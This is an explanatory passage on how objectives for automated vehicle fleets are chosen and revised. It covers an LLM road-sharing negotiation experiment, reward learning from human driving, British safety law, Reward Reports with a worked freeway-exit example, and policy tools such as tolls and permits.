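Simulated drivers that reason in words might capture more of this give and take than a formula does. In *Sharing the Road*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had two copies of a language model, Gemma 3 12B, negotiate over the width of a road. One represented all the automated vehicles and the other all the human drivers. In each of up to five rounds, both agents claimed a share of the road and sent a message. They had a deal once their claims added up to no more than the whole road. If they never agreed, each side got a share in proportion to its traffic, but the delay cut that share to 66% of its full value.

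Zhou and colleagues ran 1,080 negotiations across 45 mixes of traffic. They told each agent either to get as much road as possible or to seek a fair division. In half the negotiations, they also gave both agents facts about traffic flow and safety, and the table shows these.

| Instructions | Negotiations that ended in agreement |
|---|---|
| Both agents aggressive | 32% |
| Only the human drivers' agent fair | 55% |
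| Only the automated vehicles' agent fair | 84% |
| Both agents fair | 99% |

Two fair agents usually agreed in the first round, but they sometimes left part of the road unclaimed. They reached a deal that used enough of the road to count as efficient in 73% of negotiations. When aggressive agents reached a deal, they almost always used nearly the whole road, but they agreed so seldom that only 31% of their negotiations produced an efficient deal. Zhou and colleagues also report that aggressive agents had particular trouble when the two kinds of traffic were equally dense. That finding is based on one agreement in 15 attempts, compared with 42 in 120 otherwise.

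Fairness helped more on the automated vehicles' side than on the human drivers' side. When Zhou and colleagues withheld the traffic facts, this difference shrank from 29 percentage points to 16. They suggest that the human drivers' agent had used facts such as the variability of human reaction times to justify claiming more space. But the instructions also differed. The automated vehicles' aggressive agent was told to maximise its share "even if this harms" human drivers, while the human drivers' aggressive agent was told to do so even if this reduced the other side's share. The harsher wording could explain some of the difference.

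The experiment provides very little evidence about drivers. People at a merge have a few seconds, exchange no messages and negotiate only for themselves. Agents told to be fair agreed more often than agents told to be aggressive, which mostly shows that the model follows instructions. The study used one model, with three repetitions of each case, and did not compare the results with real traffic. Recorded merges like the 92 that Schwarting and colleagues used would allow such a comparison if the agents controlled individual cars and had to predict who gave way.

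## Who sets the objective and how it is revised

Somebody has to choose every number in an objective, from the penalty for a crash to the weight on other people's time. Designers can infer these numbers from recordings of human driving, learn them from people's comparisons of drives, or adjust them by hand until the car drives well. The law then limits the result, mainly on safety.

### Objectives learned from people

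Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to a reward function. Designers list features of a drive, such as speed, jerk and the gap to the car ahead, and a program looks for weights that make the recorded drives look like good choices. In a common version, the probability that a driver picks drive $\tau$ is

$$P(\tau)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_k\theta_k f_k(\tau)\Big)$$

where $f_k(\tau)$ is the value of feature $k$ and $\theta_k$ is its weight. At the weights that make the recordings most probable, the model's average for each feature equals the recorded average. If time gap is one of the features and the recorded drivers kept an average gap of one second, the fitted model will do the same. The method therefore can't discover that everybody would be better off with longer gaps. It also can't easily tell a driver who likes short gaps from one who keeps them short so that nobody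 cuts in.

Recordings also provide little information about effects on the whole network. In the earlier example with a bridge and a detour, every driver takes the bridge. A program that analysed recordings of these drivers would correctly infer that they want to minimise their own travel time. A fleet trained on that objective would take the bridge too, so the average journey would not get any shorter.

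People who compare drives can approve of behaviour that human drivers rarely show. The usual model assumes that a person prefers drive $A$ to drive $B$ with probability

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(G(A)-G(B))}}$$

where $G$ is the total reward of a drive. A lead of one point means that people choose $A$ 73% of the time, and a lead of three points means 95%. The program adjusts the reward function until these probabilities fit the answers.

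People who rate a controller from a ten-second clip filmed in the passenger seat can't see a traffic wave that reaches drivers a kilometre back a minute later. They may also prefer the kind of driving they are used to. A view from above, with every driver's delay shown beside it, would give them more information, but whoever designed the display would decide which effects they noticed.

### Adjusting the weights by hand

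Most designers in Knox and colleagues' survey adjusted their rewards by trial and error, which can settle questions of value that nobody has discussed. Suppose a reward subtracts one point for each second that the drivers behind lose and two points each time the car brakes hard. Test passengers complain about the braking, so an engineer raises that penalty to four points. The car will now delay the drivers behind by up to four seconds, instead of two, to avoid braking hard once. The engineer wanted to make the ride more comfortable and probably didn't think about whether the added delay to other drivers was justified.

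*Assured Autonomy* (2020), on trust in autonomous systems, describes measuring their effects on society and the environment as a moral and political question as much as a technical one. Engineers could make the choice of weights easier to discuss by dividing every weight by the weight on other people's delay. In the example, "hard braking: 4" would become "one hard stop by our car counts as much as four seconds of delay to other drivers", which a city councillor could question without reading code.

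### What the law requires

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Under the Act, a vehicle needs authorisation to drive itself, and the transport secretary must judge whether it can do so "safely and legally". A statement of safety principles guides that judgement. The Act requires the principles to aim for safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers" and for safer roads in Great Britain than there would be without these vehicles.

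The government published a draft of the principles in June 2026. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) explains how the government chose the standard. The law commissions had consulted on three options: as safe as a careful and competent driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer than the average driver. Respondents disagreed, so the commissions recommended that a minister set the standard. In the draft, the government chose "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, the lowest level that the Act's wording allows. The department argues that nobody has defined a higher standard in a measurable way, and that requiring one would delay vehicles that could save lives.

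A careful and competent driver is better than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Suppose careful drivers do 90% of the driving and have one crash per million kilometres, while the other 10% is done by people who crash ten times as often. The average is then 1.9 crashes per million kilometres. An automated vehicle with 1.5 would crash 21% less often than the average driver but 50% more often than a careful one. The department cites Waymo's own peer-reviewed research, which reported 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles in the US. A reduction that large would meet either standard in this example, though the department notes that the results come from one operator and may not carry over to Britain.

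The draft contains no numerical target. Britain will have too few automated vehicles for statistically reliable crash rates in the near future, and crash figures arrive too late to help with authorisation. Instead, the draft lists ten kinds of behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, responding to hazards and driving predictably. Three of its provisions bear directly on a learned objective:

- Vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".
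- They should be considerate around people who are most at risk in a collision, such as cyclists and children.
- Human driving data used to judge whether a vehicle is safe should represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

The last provision would filter out some bad habits in recordings, but a sober, attentive driver can still follow closely enough to help start a traffic wave. The first provision leaves designers to decide what increase in risk is proportionate. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, Clinch and Chamberlayne say their law firm objects that "be considerate around" is weaker than the standard the draft is meant to uphold. None of the ten principles mentions delay or traffic flow, so a fleet could follow them all and still lengthen other people's journeys.

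The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. In October, techUK, the technology industry's trade association, said in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* that the department still had to analyse the responses and that Parliament must approve the final statement. Passengers in London have been able to book self-driving taxis since 3 September, but a safety driver sits behind the wheel. Fully autonomous vehicles are not yet available on British roads, according to Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026).

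The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe has drafted an international regulation with a similar standard, which requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers would also have to present a structured safety case and monitor their vehicles in service. In June 2026 the Department for Transport expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027, if adopted.

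In the United States, regulators rely heavily on reports and permits. Gilbert (2022) notes in *Sociotechnical Specification for the Broader Impacts of Autonomous Vehicles* that companies must report to federal and state regulators any crashes and disengagements (when automated driving is switched off during a trip). California used its permit powers in November 2026 to bar driverless Waymo cars from its freeways. Regulators can use such powers to respond to bad driving, but the powers give designers no guidance on how to weigh a passenger's time against anyone else's.

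### Which effects belong in the objective

Gilbert's article summarises a paper he wrote with Aaron Snoswell, Michael Dennis, Rowan McAllister and Cathy Wu, who also led the work on Project Flow. They sort the effects of automated fleets by how much is left for people to settle before a designer can control for each effect.

| Type of problem | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Only the work of measuring the effect and controlling for it | Air quality near the road |
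| Sociotechnical | A fuller account of what to control, and why | Extra trips that people make because travel has become easier |
| Social | An agreed definition of the problem | Cobalt mining for car batteries in developing countries |

(The article does not label its examples, so the placement of the second is an interpretation.)

To see how a technical problem might enter an objective, suppose a car loses points every second equal to the sum of $1/d^2$ over everyone nearby, where $d$ is each person's distance from the exhaust in metres. On a five-minute drive along a high street, with 40 people always ten metres away, it would lose 120 points. On a seven-minute bypass, with five people always 20 metres away, it would lose about 5. The car would take the bypass unless the objective also deducted more than about 115 points for the extra two minutes of its passengers' time.

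Even this example involves a value judgment. If every car makes the same choice, the five people beside the bypass breathe exhaust that used to be spread over 40 others. The label "technical" fits measuring air quality better than deciding who should breathe the bad air. An effect can need more than one kind of work, so the three types are most useful as a list of what to settle next. Gilbert says the sorting is not a firm statement of what designers should control, and hopes that other groups will use it to press their own interests.

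He and his co-authors do want designers to take responsibility for traffic flow, which companies tend to treat as outside their remit. They argue mainly that a fleet acts more like a moving bottleneck than a single driver. If thousands of cars run the same software, a small change in following distance affects a whole road, whether or not anyone intended it. Designers could use this influence to make access to roads cheaper or fairer, or reduce the cost of repairs. Ignoring it could do harm. If automation let roads carry twice as many vehicles, greenhouse gas emissions could rise even if the cars were electric.

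One objection is that private firms would then make road policy. A company that manages traffic flow decides, in effect, which streets fill up and who waits, and voters can't remove its engineers. Gilbert replies that companies should not take over the roads or dictate policy alone. He expects automated fleets will have to become public utilities or answer to public officials, who could check that a fleet's specification doesn't break clear commitments.

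The reply is right that leaving traffic flow out of the objective doesn't make a fleet neutral. But it only partly answers the objection, because he also says it is unclear how companies and governments would coordinate. An official who sees a fleet's specification only after the company has written it has much less influence than one who helps choose the measures. A city would also need its own engineers to check the company's claims.

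### A Reward Report for a freeway

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, by Gilbert, Snoswell and colleagues, proposes a document that officials and the public could check. A Reward Report explains what a system optimises and why, and its owners update it as they learn what the system does in use. The descriptions of data and models that developers already publish usually cover a system at one moment.

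One reason to keep updating the objective is exogenous feedback, in which a system changes the world around it. For example, navigation apps sent drivers on a shortcut through Los Gatos, California, and congested its suburban roads. *Reward Reports* argues that designers can't avoid such effects in practice, because no reward function or planning horizon covers everything. Interconnects' *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* adds that researchers know little about how several learning systems will interact, which would matter if two companies' fleets adapted to each other on the same road.

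*Reward Reports* includes a hypothetical example of a traffic-smoothing deployment at a freeway exit, where the reward combines a desired speed with a penalty for short headways. The table uses the six sections of a reward report, and its entries are invented for a similar deployment.

| Section | What it records | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, when, and how to reach them | A state road authority, on weekday mornings, with a public phone number |
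| Optimisation intent | The goal, the measures in the reward, other measures to watch, and known failures | Rewards steady speed and long headways; watches throughput and crashes; warns of cars that stop on a ramp to raise the average speed |
| Institutional interface | Who is affected, and how they can contest decisions | Drivers, a bus company and residents near the exit; complaints get a reply within 30 days |
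| Implementation | The formula, sensors, algorithm and limitations | Gives the reason for each weight; sensors cover only the freeway |
| Evaluation | Tests before and after launch | Simulation first, then a comparison of days with the controller on and off |
| Maintenance | Review dates, events that trigger an early review, and a changelog | Review every six months, or sooner if ten people make the same complaint |

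Suppose that, a month after launch, residents and bus drivers complain about queues on the street beyond the exit. The freeway measures all look good. Every hour, 1,000 freeway drivers save 30 seconds each, or 8.3 vehicle-hours in total. None of the sensors covers the street, so the complaints are the only sign of a problem. They trigger a review, and the team logs them in the changelog and installs sensors there. The team then finds that 300 drivers an hour now lose a minute each, because cars reach the exit faster than the street can take them.

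The team adds average delay on the street to the measures it watches. It then has to decide whether to change the objective. The street loses 5 vehicle-hours each hour, less than the freeway gains, so an objective that simply added up everyone's delay might leave the controller as it is. The road authority decides that a minute is too much to ask of people who gain nothing, and sets a limit:

$$\text{maximise the freeway reward}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\text{average added delay on the street}\le 20\text{ seconds}$$

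After the controller is retrained, freeway drivers save 15 seconds instead of 30, and the net saving falls from 3.3 vehicle-hours to 2.5. The changelog records the complaint, the measurement, the new limit, who approved it and how much it reduced the time saved. An engineer who later notices that the freeway could run faster without the limit can find out why it is there.

The team could also have monitored street delay without including it in the objective. *Reward Reports* asks designers to explain such choices. The controller isn't rewarded for exploiting faults in a measure outside the objective, so that measure can serve as an independent check. But the controller also wouldn't be rewarded for shortening the queue.

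### Whether anyone uses these reports

Besides the hypothetical freeway exit, *Reward Reports* covers three real systems: Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot, the film-recommendation site MovieLens, and DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero. There seems to be no public case of a vehicle company or road authority keeping such a report. The project's website, also called *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, offers a template and a guide for contributors, and says many questions remain about how the idea applies to different systems.

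The MovieLens report is the best evidence that the format can capture a real history. The site once required new users to rate at least 15 films before it recommended any. This took 6.8 minutes on average, and 12.6% of new users never finished. In November 2014 the researchers replaced the requirement with a quick choice among groups of films. In the same version of the site, they also changed the ranking formula to give recent popularity a 10% weight alongside each user's predicted rating. However, the changelog mostly lists what changed, and readers have to look in other sections for the reasons.

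The MuZero report is much less detailed. Its entry for engineering tricks that strongly affect performance reads only "Not documented", and it does not cover how well the published tests predict the program's behaviour. Lambert, in *Deep RL Course documentation*, says the burden of documentation falls on the public because the companies behind many influential systems are largely unregulated. For a robotaxi fleet, outsiders could record complaints and measure queues, but only the company could supply the weights and explain them. A voluntary report would probably be weakest on what other road users most need to know.

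Road authorities have gone through a similar process without Reward Reports. In the Twin Cities, complaints about ramp meters led to a test and then to a cap on waiting times, but only because the legislature ordered the test. A Reward Report can make a problem easier to see, but someone still needs the power to demand a change.

### Who gains from a considerate car

A taxi company sells quick, comfortable trips to its passengers, while a road authority answers to everyone who uses the road or lives beside it. If a taxi holds back to absorb a traffic wave, its passenger might lose 5 seconds while 20 drivers behind it save 1 second each. At $20 an hour, the passenger's loss is worth about 3 cents and the other drivers' gain about 11 cents. The road authority would want the taxi to hold back, but the company has little reason to do so, because the 20 drivers don't pay it.

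A company with a larger fleet has more reason to smooth the wave, because more of the people behind are its own customers. If it carries a share $s$ of those people, its customers save $20s$ seconds in total, which exceeds the 5 seconds lost once $s$ is above 25%. A company with 30% of the traffic might therefore smooth the wave voluntarily, while one with 2% would ignore it. But a company that large could also raise fares or neglect streets where it has few customers, so a monopoly is a poor way to solve the problem.

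### Tolls, mandates and public fleets

A toll can make the company account for other people's time. If the company pays for the delay each taxi causes, it can subtract the charge in its reward function, just as Psarou and colleagues' router subtracts the time it adds to other journeys. The road authority then sets the weight on other people's time without having to read the company's code. Human drivers can pay the same toll, but the flat charge would burden poorer drivers more unless the authority returned some of the revenue to them.

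The delay that each vehicle causes is hard to measure, because calculating it takes a lot of computation even in a simulation. A charge for distance or time on busy roads is much easier to collect, but a company would pay the same for a taxi that smooths traffic as for one that disrupts it. If the authority instead paid companies for every mile driven in smoothing mode, a company could send out empty cars to earn the money, which would be reward hacking by a firm rather than a controller. Charging for empty miles seems a more sensible place to start, because Waymo already reports them to California's regulator.

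A mandate requires the same behaviour from every company, so a company whose vehicles drive considerately doesn't lose customers to its rivals. Mandates work best for behaviour that inspectors can test and that helps almost everywhere, such as not blocking a junction. A fixed following distance is less suitable, because longer gaps can help at a merge but reduce throughput elsewhere. A mandate for automated vehicles would leave most drivers in mixed traffic free to behave as before.

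Permits can set specific conditions. In April 2026 the British government laid regulations before Parliament for a permit scheme covering automated passenger services. The Department for Transport's *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026) focuses on safety and accessibility. A permit could in principle also limit empty cruising on residential streets, or require a company to publish the delay its vehicles cause and the weights in its objective. A city could then tighten the conditions if queues grew, without waiting for a new law.

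With a public fleet, the road authority could choose the whole objective itself, but it would have to choose the vehicles carefully. If a bus with 40 passengers held back for 5 seconds to absorb the wave in the example, its passengers would lose a total of 200 seconds to save 20 drivers a total of 20 seconds. A maintenance truck or an empty bus on its way to the depot would be a better choice. However, there may be too few of these vehicles on the right roads at rush hour to make much difference.

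Public ownership also doesn't guarantee a good objective. MnDOT was a public agency when its engineers discounted the waits on its ramps.
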